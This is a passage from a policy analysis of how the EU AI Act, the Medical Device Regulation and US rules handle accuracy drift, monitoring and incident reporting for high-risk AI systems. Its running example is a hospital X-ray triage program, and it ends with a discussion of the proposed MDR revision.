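Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Accuracy is one of those requirements, so the provider has to look for drift even if it never updates the system. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. In CERRE's example of the two hospital programs, the vendor of the risk score would have to consider the alarm program that reads the scores, but the vendor may not know that the alarm program exists.

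The article doesn't specify what to measure, how often, or how large a decline is acceptable. The provider decides this in a monitoring plan, which is part of its technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The July 2026 amendment requires only guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, and Recital 41 of the European Union's text calls that template voluntary, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. But a binding template could have required every provider to state a minimum accuracy and a schedule for checking it. If the Commission publishes the template on the deadline, providers of credit scores and hiring tools will get it three months before their duties begin.

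Under Article 72(4), makers of Section A products can add the AI Act's elements to the monitoring plan they already have under sector law, provided the result protects people equally well. Financial institutions have the same option for credit scoring. Article 72(4) still refers to adding these elements "using the template", although the template is now voluntary.

### What the hospital has to do

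Article 26(5) requires the hospital to monitor the program on the basis of the instructions for use, which the company writes. If the instructions require the hospital to compare the program's alerts with the radiologists' final reports every month, the hospital must do so. If they only require staff to report error messages, reporting them is probably enough. The company therefore strongly influences what its customers find out about its product.

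The hospital must also inform the company "where relevant", but Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide performance data. A company that wants the final diagnoses for every image should require them in its contract. It should also ask for them promptly, because the hospital has to keep the program's logs for only six months unless the program's purpose or another law requires longer.

Article 26(4) is one of the few rules that a change in the product's surroundings can trigger when the product itself stays the same. It requires a hospital that controls the program's input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the program's purpose. If the hospital buys a scanner that the company never tested, it may breach this rule before anyone has measured a loss of accuracy.

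If the hospital has reason to think that the program presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the company and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the program. Stopping is a sensible response to a dangerous fault, but it is drastic when performance is declining gradually. A hospital that relies on the program to sort its images may therefore prefer to phone the company informally, or may avoid checking closely for problems.

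### Suppliers of underlying models

A provider that builds its system on another company's model depends on that company to warn it of changes. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment added AI models to the article by name and made breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

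The article doesn't mention notice of updates, but a hiring-tool vendor can hardly monitor its product properly if the underlying model can change without its knowledge. The agreement should therefore require notice and enough time to test the new version against the old one. A small vendor may find it hard to get these terms from a large model company.

### Which authority is responsible

Under Article 74, the authority that already supervises a sector usually enforces the AI Act there too. For the X-ray program this is the medical device authority, and for a bank's credit score it is the financial supervisor. Member states can choose another body if they ensure coordination. The authority can demand full access to a provider's documentation and to its training and test data.

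This arrangement also helps where member states have not appointed authorities for some AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment was published in July 2026, reports that several had still not done so. Device authorities and bank supervisors already exist, although they may have few people who can evaluate a machine-learning model.

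Since the amendment, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and it receives their incident reports. The exceptions include products under Annex I and systems from financial institutions. If a company sells a hiring tool built on its own model and then replaces that model with a competitor's, it would normally report later incidents to a national authority instead. That authority would have no record of earlier problems unless the AI Office had shared its records.

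### Banks as deployers and as providers

Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a bank that deploys an AI system is deemed to fulfil its monitoring duty if it follows the EU's internal governance rules for financial institutions. If the bank is also the provider of its scoring system, Article 17(4) sets a similar rule for most of the quality management system that providers need, but not for risk management, post-market monitoring or incident reporting. The bank must meet the AI Act's own requirements on these three, even if its supervisor is satisfied with its governance.

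The distinction makes some sense, because a provider is responsible for the product and a deployer only for using it. It works less well when a vendor develops the score. The vendor has the full monitoring duty under Article 72 but doesn't know which borrowers defaulted. The bank does know, but it fulfills its own duty under the AI Act by following governance rules. Those rules were written to keep the bank sound and don't necessarily require it to send loan outcomes to a vendor. It is also unclear whether the concession covers only monitoring or also the duty to inform the provider.

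A bank that follows the American guidance SR 26-2 would at least compare the score with actual defaults. There too, the contract determines whether the vendor gets the results.

### Surveillance under the Medical Device Regulation

The MDR already requires much of what Article 72 will add. Under Articles 83 and 84, a manufacturer must actively gather data on its device's quality, performance and safety throughout the device's lifetime, following a written plan. The plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A careful company would include a minimum sensitivity, but the MDR doesn't require one.

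For a device in class IIa or above, Article 86 also requires a periodic safety update report. The manufacturer must update it at least every two years for class IIa and every year for class IIb. If the X-ray program is in either class, the company gives the report to its notified body, and the device authority sees it only on request. A decline recorded in the report may therefore never reach a public authority.

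According to OpenRegulatory's summary of the MDCG guidance, the AI Act adds the following to this surveillance: continuous checks of AI performance, interactions with other AI systems, logs, feedback from deployers and continued compliance with Articles 8 to 15. Compliance with those articles is the largest addition because it includes matters such as bias and human oversight that a device maker's surveillance might otherwise omit.

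Article 88 of the MDR comes closest to a rule on drift. It requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious in themselves, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable danger. The MDR's definition of an incident includes a "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device, so a loss of accuracy qualifies. But the manufacturer chooses the statistical method and observation period in advance, and it can count only the incidents it learns of.

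### Reports from automated vehicles

Reporting duties for automated vehicles depend less on someone being injured. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the maker of a fully automated vehicle must report to the authorities every year on how the driving system has performed. The report should show that the system's safety record on the road is consistent with the performance assessed before sale. The maker has one month to report serious safety problems that it must remedy. UN Regulation 171 also requires regular reports on systems that assist a supervising driver, such as Tesla's.

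If a robotaxi gradually became worse at detecting cyclists, its maker should therefore tell the authority even if nobody had been hurt. The maker can do this more easily than a medical device company because it collects data from its own vehicles and doesn't have to ask a hospital.

These duties cover driving automation, but ordinary emergency braking has no equivalent annual report. Under Regulation 2018/858, the carmaker must inform the authority if a vehicle presents a serious risk or no longer conforms to the rules. The braking model that fails to recognise electric scooters might meet neither condition, because it would still pass the tests with standard targets.

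### What counts as a serious incident

A company must monitor its system for the problems its monitoring duties cover, but incident rules determine what it must report to an authority. Article 73 of the AI Act and Article 87 of the MDR set nearly the same reporting deadlines but have different triggers.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | MDR, Article 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | An incident that led, or might lead, to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat |
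| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Deadline after a death | 10 days | 10 days, and the same for an unexpected serious deterioration in health |
| Shortest deadline | 2 days, for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 days, for a serious public health threat |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Device authority where the incident occurred |

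Both laws require the company to report as soon as it has established a likely causal link, with the deadline as an outer limit. The most important difference is that the MDR covers near misses. If a nurse catches a collapsed lung that the program missed and the patient recovers fully, Article 87 of the MDR may still require a report because the patient might have died. Article 73 of the AI Act does not require one, because nobody suffered serious harm.

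To avoid double reporting, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports about medical devices to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73(9) does the same for Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the draft applies this limit to financial firms subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires banks to report major IT incidents. The limit changes little for credit scores, since the harm they cause is mostly unfair treatment, which remains reportable.

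The European Commission was due to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft that September and, in its announcement, asked for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting regimes. The draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), has a heading for an example of the special rule on medical devices, with only empty brackets under it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version was still missing after the July 2026 amendment, and the Commission does not appear to have published it as of early December.

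The draft is clearer about drift. It lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, but explains that the Act requires only serious incidents to be reported. Whether an incident is serious depends on its consequences, including indirect ones, such as a doctor choosing the wrong treatment because of a wrong analysis of a scan. A drop in accuracy with no known consequences therefore does not have to be reported under Article 73.

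Under Article 73(6), a provider must tell the authority about an incident before investigating in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. The draft lists software updates, changed configurations and overwritten training data among the possible alterations. A provider can comply by keeping a copy of the version involved and telling the authority before releasing a corrected one. A system that learns in use is harder to preserve, because it may have changed again by the time anyone discovers the injury. Its provider would need to save regular copies of the model.

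### Three cases

Suppose the X-ray program has passed its joint assessment and the AI Act's duties for medical devices apply in full. The table shows how three kinds of harm would be handled.

| Case | Who could notice | Report under the MDR | Report under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loss of accuracy, no known injury | The hospital, if it compares alerts with final diagnoses | Judgement: depends on whether the company learns of the decline and how it assesses the danger | Only if the hospital or company concludes that the program presents a risk |
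| An injured patient | The treating doctor or the radiologist | Yes, by the company | The hospital must inform the company and the authority |
| Worse results for one ethnic group | The hospital or company, if it has data on ethnicity | Only if patients suffered serious harm or might have | Yes, if the difference breaches laws protecting fundamental rights |

**Slow loss of accuracy.** The company has declared a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital sees 100 collapsed lungs a year, so its staff expect the program to miss about ten. After the hospital changes its scanner settings, sensitivity falls to 84%, so the program misses about 16. The radiologists find the extra six later in the day, and as far as anyone knows, no patient is seriously harmed.

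A radiologist who finds one of these cases has little reason to report it, because the company said from the start that the program would miss some. The six extra cases look exactly like the ten expected ones. Even if the hospital counted every miss, it would have only slightly better than an even chance of seeing a rise that was statistically significant at the usual 5% level within a year. If the instructions don't require such a count, perhaps no one will make one.

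If the company does learn of the decline, it has duties under both laws. A sensitivity of 84% probably breaches the AI Act's accuracy requirement, so Article 20 requires a correction. If the decline also presents a risk, the company must inform the authority. Under the MDR, it must consider whether the missed cases "might lead" to serious harm, and it could hardly deny that a missed collapsed lung might. Retraining the program to restore its accuracy might count as a field safety corrective action, a correction that reduces the danger of a serious incident, which the company must also report under Article 87. But the company could describe the retraining as a routine improvement, and an outsider would find it hard to prove otherwise.

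The law has rules that could bring the decline to an authority's attention, but they all depend on someone having measured it. The hospital can follow its instructions and the company can follow its plan without either measuring the decline, in which case no one reports it.

Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit how Article 20 of the AI Act, on corrective action, applies to medical devices, but not Articles 72 and 73. If it did so because it judged that device law already covers corrective action well enough, an authority would learn of a decline in accuracy mainly through the MDR or from a hospital that had stopped using the program.

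If the program fails to flag a collapsed lung and the patient suffers brain damage after the image waits for five hours, the doctors will notice the injury but may not connect it with the program. A missing alert leaves no trace on the screen, so the hospital may blame the delay on a busy department. Someone has to check the log to see that the program placed the image near the bottom of the list.

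Once the hospital identifies a serious incident, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the company immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Taylor Wessing (2025) reads "immediately" in the Commission's draft as within 24 hours. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, the hospital must report the incident itself if the company doesn't answer within 24 hours. The company reports to the device authority under the MDR, within ten days if the deterioration was unexpected. It doesn't file a second report under the AI Act.

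The AI Act improves on the MDR by giving the hospital a duty to report. The MDR only calls on member states to encourage doctors and patients to report, although some countries have made reporting compulsory. But the AI Act doesn't make clear whether the limit in Article 73(10) also applies to the hospital's notice to the authority, so a cautious hospital would send one.

The authority now hears about one patient. It may ask whether the program has become less accurate, but it can't tell from a single missed case, since a program with a sensitivity of 90% misses one case in ten even when its accuracy hasn't changed.

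If an AI system's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% among patients of African descent and stayed the same for everyone else, most hospitals probably wouldn't notice. Many European hospitals don't routinely record ethnic origin, and those that do may see too few cases in the group to detect the change.

Article 4a, added by the July 2026 amendment, now lets deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It does not require deployers to look for bias. The company must examine its training and test data for bias, but those data may not represent the hospital's current patients.

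If someone does find the difference, the company may have to report it under the AI Act, because EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in healthcare. The Commission's draft would require a report only if the breach significantly interferes with people's rights "on a large scale". That condition is not in the Act, which refers only to an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to the draft, the condition is needed to keep authorities from receiving reports that call for no action. But a company with ten hospital customers could argue that even a severe decline at one of them is not large-scale.

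The report goes to an authority that each member state chooses, which need not be the device authority. That authority must then inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Before the July 2026 amendment, those bodies could request documents only about systems in Annex III, such as hiring tools. They can now also request documents about the X-ray program, through the market surveillance authority.

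If the same decline injures one of these patients, the company must also report the injury to the device authority under the MDR. That authority may then investigate what looks like an isolated medical error while another investigates discrimination, even though both problems come from the same decline in the model's accuracy. Article 74 of the AI Act requires member states to help authorities coordinate, but someone still has to recognise that the two reports have the same cause.

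### American reports and recalls

Reports from the United States can be used to test whether incident reporting reveals drift, because the country has far more experience with AI devices and its rules are broader than Article 73. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. If such reports could reveal gradual declines, the FDA's public database should contain examples.

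Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined reports on AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. They linked 943 reports to a group of 823 devices, but nearly all the reports concerned fewer than five devices, so the database had no reports for most AI devices. The researchers concluded that its categories are badly suited to problems such as a change in the patients or in the relation between the data and the disease.

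A lack of reports about a device could mean that it works well. But all four unchanged programs in Kopanitsa's study lost accuracy within two years, so it is hard to believe that hundreds of devices had no decline worth recording. The four programs came from a single organisation, so we can't tell from them how many American devices were affected.

Existing reports often leave out the AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. About a quarter described a problem that might have involved the AI, and a third contained too little information to tell. A reporter can describe a broken cable much more easily than a model that has become less reliable.

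Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices in *More than algorithms*. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of them, far more than problems with the algorithm did. This fits the evidence that many problems originate outside the model. But people noticed each of these events individually, for example because an image was visibly poor, and they would be less likely to report a small change that affects every image.

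The same study found that problems with how people used a device made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to involve harm. Under the Commission's draft, the AI Act's reporting duty would not cover harm caused by users' unexpected errors. If hospital staff gradually stop checking images that the program ranks as routine, the company might attribute the resulting injury to user error, even though the program's falling accuracy contributed to it.

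Recalls show a similar pattern. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear so soon were probably in the product from the start, and better testing before sale might have caught them. Recalls for slow drift would tend to come later. But a company will recall a device for drift only if it knows about it, so we can't tell from these figures how common drift is.

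### The FDA's questions about performance in use

On 30 September 2025, the FDA requested comment on measuring the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures hospitals and companies use, where they get the data, what should trigger a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. It also asked how clinicians' use of a device affects the results. The FDA stated that the request was not guidance and did not announce any new requirements. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025.

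In draft guidance that January, the FDA had encouraged companies applying to sell an AI device to describe how they would monitor its performance. The agency can also order a company to study a device after sale, but only for certain kinds of device, such as those whose failure would likely have serious health consequences. It has no general rule like Article 72 that requires every maker of a high-risk AI device to keep measuring its accuracy.

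As of early December 2026, a year after the comments closed, the FDA does not appear to have turned them into a monitoring requirement. One difficulty is that the FDA regulates the companies, but the diagnoses needed to measure accuracy are held by hospitals. Requiring companies to measure accuracy would work only if hospitals shared their data, and the FDA has little power to make them. American hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices, but they don't have to report that a program now misses 16 collapsed lungs a year instead of 10.

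## Whether AI requirements should be moved into sector law

The AI Act's monitoring duty for hospitals may never apply to the X-ray program. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would also move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which already covers cars. The program would then be subject almost entirely to device law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the revision.

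### Where the revision stands

The Parliament has voted once before to move medical devices to Section B. It did so by a large majority on 26 March 2026, during the negotiations on the July amendment, according to Medical Device Network, a trade news site. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. The deal moved only machinery. The Council had insisted on applying both laws to devices, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that its position prevailed.

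The MDR revision has reopened the question. In June, the Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). By late November, it planned to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, criticised that version for exempting devices from the AI Act, so the committee appears to have kept the move to sector law.

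The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband objected in *Medizinprodukte* that this text, too, would lower AI safety requirements. The objection suggests that the member states have accepted at least part of the move. In June, several of them had supported a single framework for AI devices, while others wanted to strengthen the Commission's powers to write AI rules for the sector. If both institutions now accept the move, the main remaining question is what will replace the AI Act.

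The revision would also reduce monitoring under the MDR itself. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), manufacturers would update their periodic safety reports less often. They would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, no serious deterioration in health and no public health threat. This appears to cover near misses, such as a collapsed lung that the program missed and a nurse caught. Notified bodies could audit companies remotely, and only every two years if there were no safety issues. They would make unannounced visits only when they had a specific reason.

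Certificates would no longer be limited to five years' validity. Renewal is useful for a program that slowly gets worse, because someone outside the company has to look at it again. The Council may have kept some renewals, since Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform*, a statement by an industry association, complains that the Council's position retains a duty to recertify. In June, the member states broadly supported the changes to monitoring, but several worried about their cumulative effect. The committee's version probably includes most of the changes, since it closely follows the Commission's.

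### The case for one device law

MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, wants a single procedure under device law. In its *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), it argues that this would reduce duplication, lower costs and give patients faster access to devices. Its members would benefit financially, but the argument is strong for products that change after deployment.

For the X-ray company, the move would replace two tests for each update with one. The AI Act could no longer require an immediate correction while the MDR made the company wait. The revision would also require notified bodies to sort changes into those a company can make without notice, those it can make without prior approval, and those that need approval. Where appropriate, the company and the notified body would agree on a change plan in advance. The company could then retrain the program to detect collapsed lungs in elderly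 patients under a plan with a clear basis in device law.

The move would also remove a reason not to update old models. If the AI Act's high-risk duties never applied to devices, a company could retrain its program without losing an exemption from them. But the replacement rules could recreate this incentive if they also exempted devices already on sale until their design changed.

The scarcity of notified bodies is a weaker argument for moving the requirements. The Commission counts 51 of these bodies for medical devices and 19 for laboratory tests, in an industry of more than 38,000 companies, and attributes part of the risk of shortages to their limited capacity. But the AI Act already lets one body assess a device under both laws in one procedure. Under the proposal, bodies that assess AI devices would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies. Moving devices to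 another list would give them fewer provisions to check, but they would need the same specialists, and the move would not increase the number available.

The cost of the duplication is also unclear, because the AI Act's duties for devices do not apply yet. The Commission evaluated the device regulations and estimated the savings from changing them, but it made no impact assessment. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission considered one unnecessary because the key features of device law would stay the same. That argument is reasonable for changes to audits and paperwork, but poor for removing most of the AI Act's duties for devices, because the effects on patients depend on what device law leaves out.

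Stephen Gilbert, who researches medical device regulation in Dresden, supports moving the AI Act's requirements into the MDR because companies would understand better how the two sets of rules fit together. But he told Medical Device Network that he had a "major caveat", since it was unclear when or if the move would happen. He expected a disorderly transition and was unsure whether all of the requirements would survive it.

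### What device law leaves out

The German Medical Association (2026) shares the aim of simpler rules but thinks the Commission's method would weaken protection. Its main objection is that the MDR has no concept of a deployer. Under the AI Act, a hospital must assign people to oversee the X-ray program, check that any input data it controls are suitable, monitor the program and report problems. These duties would disappear. The association represents doctors, who have an interest in rules that keep them in charge, but the duties it wants would also fall on the hospitals where they work.

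The most serious loss for drift would be the rule on input data. That rule applies when the hospital starts using the program with a scanner the company never tested, even though the company has changed nothing. The MDR would still require the company to monitor its product, but the company might not know about the scanner.

The Commission could add some AI requirements to the MDR by delegated act, but probably not the duties on human oversight and deployers. Its new power would let it amend Annex I, which sets requirements for the design, performance and labelling of devices, not for the hospitals that use them. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act also can't change the essential elements of a law. The association therefore wants the Parliament and the Council to write those duties into the MDR itself.

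It also objects to the instruction that the Commission "take into account" the AI Act's technical requirements, and recommends "include" instead. The proposed "take into account" instruction is the weak kind that already applies to vehicles, and it omits the AI Act's articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports, which the new rules for machinery must reflect. The MDR has its own surveillance rules, so the omission matters less than it would for cars, but nothing would require the Commission to add checks for bias or for interactions with other AI systems.

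The replacement rules might not cover some software. The revision would put certain programs in lower risk classes. If a program fell into the lowest class, its maker could certify it without a notified body, and the program would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. The Commission's duty to consider the AI Act's requirements covers only high-risk systems and devices that use them as safety components, so that duty would not apply to the program.

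Still, device law can deal with drift better than the AI Act does. The EU's separate regulation on laboratory tests requires manufacturers to report a significant increase in erroneous results compared with a test's stated performance. The Commission's text, as circulated by the Council of the EU, keeps that rule. If a blood-test program's sensitivity fell from the declared 90% to 84%, its maker might have to report the fall even if no patient had been injured. The MDR has no such clause for the X-ray program, and the AI Act would not require a report either, because for medical devices Article 73 covers only breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Copying the clause into the MDR would do more to reveal drift than keeping Article 73, although someone would still have to measure the errors.

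TÜV-Verband's members sell testing and certification, and some are notified bodies. Fewer audits would reduce their income, so the association's warning about independent checks needs support from elsewhere. The member states that worried about the cumulative effect provide some support. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) also warns against a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act. The association's members have less to lose there, since notified bodies would assess the devices either way, though a shorter list of requirements would mean less work.

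TÜV-Verband proposes fewer checks and lower costs only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. This would suit a company that has made the same implant for years. For AI, a good record would have to include recent measurements from hospitals, because a program that was accurate three years ago may not be accurate now.

The German Medical Association adds that if the law does less to prevent harm, patients need a better chance of compensation afterwards. But the revision would also delete the MDR's requirement, added after the PIP breast implant scandal, that manufacturers have enough financial cover for injury claims. A patient injured by a program that had become less accurate could then win in court but get nothing if the manufacturer was insolvent.

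### Between the AI Act and its replacement

The Commission's text would remove devices from Section A on the day the revision enters into force, 20 days after publication. Most of the other changes would apply six months later, including the Commission's new power to add AI requirements and its duty to consider the AI Act when doing so. In the meantime, the Commission could use some existing powers, such as the power to adopt common specifications for devices. Under Recital 23, it is expected to act only "where needed", and the text sets no deadline.

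For example, if the revision entered into force on 1 January 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties for devices, due to start that August, would never apply. The Commission's new power would begin on 1 July 2028. If the Commission took a year to prepare an act and companies then had a year to comply, the new requirements would apply from July 2030, almost two years after the AI Act's would have started.

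During those two years, the X-ray company would follow the MDR as it does today. Patients would be no worse off, but they would not get the protection that the AI Act is due to provide from August 2028. No specific rule would require the company to examine its training data for bias, and the hospital would have no duty under EU law to monitor the system.

If the negotiations last longer and the revision enters into force after August 2028, the company and the hospital would prepare for the AI Act and comply with it, perhaps for only a few months. Both might then stop collecting data that they would need again under the replacement rules.

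The German Medical Association wants the move to take effect only once the replacement rules on devices and their use apply. If the Commission were late with those rules, companies would have to comply with both laws from August 2028, which would be expensive for small manufacturers. But that would give the industry a reason to press the Commission to finish on time. Under the Commission's text, a delay would cost manufacturers nothing, while patients would bear the risk. The July amendment treated machinery more cautiously by setting a deadline for its replacement rules.

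### Whether two checks find more faults than one

Supporters of keeping both laws can argue that a second check catches what the first one missed. The political scientist Martin Landau defended this kind of overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He argued that engineers duplicate parts on purpose, and that airliners are reliable because they contain so many spare systems, whereas reformers of government generally regarded duplication as waste. Duplication works only if the parts can fail independently, so a second brake is little use if both brakes depend on the same leaking pipe.

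Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the faults in medical AI. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 20% × 20% = 4%. If the second reviewer relies on the first one's file, they will tend to miss the same faults. Let s be the share of faults for which the second reviewer simply accepts the first one's finding:

share missed by both = s × 20% + (1 − s) × 4%

If the second reviewer does this half the time, both reviewers miss the same 12%. If the second reviewer does it 90% of the time, they both miss 18.4%, and the second review is hardly worth paying for.

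Even if devices stayed in Section A, a single notified body would examine one set of documents for the X-ray program under both laws. If it misunderstood the test results, the mistake would affect both parts of the assessment, so the share of missed faults would stay close to 20%.

The second law could still help by making that body look for more kinds of fault. Suppose a group of programs has 100 faults, 30 of which concern matters that only the AI Act covers, such as gaps in the training data, and the body misses 20% of the faults it looks for. If it checks only the MDR's requirements, it misses those 30 and 14 of the other 70, or 44 in all. If it checks the requirements of both laws, it misses 20. It would also miss 20 if the MDR contained the same requirements as the AI Act. So before a device goes on sale, patients benefit from a complete list of requirements, and it makes little difference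 whether the list is in one law or two.

After the sale, some of the checks are separate. The hospital has the final diagnoses, which the notified body doesn't, and the authorities that protect fundamental rights look for discrimination. Neither depends entirely on the company's file, although a hospital that only follows the company's instructions is less independent than it seems. The Commission's proposal would remove the duties the AI Act places on the hospital and the powers it gives those authorities. It would keep the notified body but let it check less often.

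In an invented example, less frequent checks raise the share of faults that the notified body misses from 20% to 30%. If a hospital independently checks the same system and misses 20% of faults, the two checks together miss 6%. Without the hospital's check, the share is 30%. A lighter check by the notified body therefore seems much easier to justify if the hospital keeps its duty to monitor. Moving the technical requirements into the MDR in full, together with the hospital's duties, would remove most of the duplication without losing this second check.

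In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the American legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argued that agencies with overlapping powers can often reduce conflict through consultation, formal agreements and joint rules, while preserving each agency's expertise. They concluded that a government therefore need not merge the agencies or take powers away from one of them. But coordination takes staff time, and sharing evidence can also spread errors. For medical AI, their approach supports sharing one file before a product is sold and keeping separate sources of information afterwards.

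### Deemed compliance, pre-emption and a lead authority

A general AI law can also stay in force but accept compliance with sector law as enough. The original version of Colorado's 2024 AI law did this, with very different conditions for banks and medical devices. Colorado has since amended the law, so the original clauses are useful here only as a drafting example.

A bank counted as fully compliant with the state's law if its supervisors examined it under published rules or guidance on high-risk AI that were at least as strict. The rules or guidance also had to require the bank to audit its systems regularly for unlawful discrimination and reduce any it found or could foresee. A bank could hardly have relied on SR 26-2 alone, because that guidance concerns financial harm and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. The clause therefore had a useful safeguard, because the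 state's requirements would apply again if federal supervisors weakened their rules.

For medical devices, the law exempted a system that the FDA had approved or cleared, without requiring that anyone monitor it. If the FDA had cleared the X-ray program, the program would have stayed exempt even if it later missed twice as many collapsed lungs. The bank clause would be the better model for the EU. Article 2(13) of the AI Act already resembles it, because the Commission can limit a requirement only where sector law protects people at least as well.

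Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law without any such comparison. American device law has long barred states from adding certain requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this bar blocked a patient's injury claims over a device with premarket approval, because the FDA had examined that device's safety in detail. The Court had allowed claims over a 510(k) device in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), partly because the FDA compares such a device with an older one and does not examine its safety as closely. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route. The distinction makes sense for faults that exist when a product goes on sale, but even a thorough review before sale can't show how accurate a program will be three years later.

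Federal pre-emption of state AI laws in general is a separate dispute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a general law pre-empting them. If it passed one without adding federal monitoring duties, states could no longer impose their own.

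The EU could instead keep both sets of requirements and put one authority in charge of coordinating them. The Commission's proposal takes a small step towards this for laboratory tests that are high-risk AI systems, by requiring device authorities to cooperate with the authorities under the AI Act. A lead authority would go further and receive every report about a product, so it could recognise when an injury report and a discrimination report came from the same decline in accuracy.
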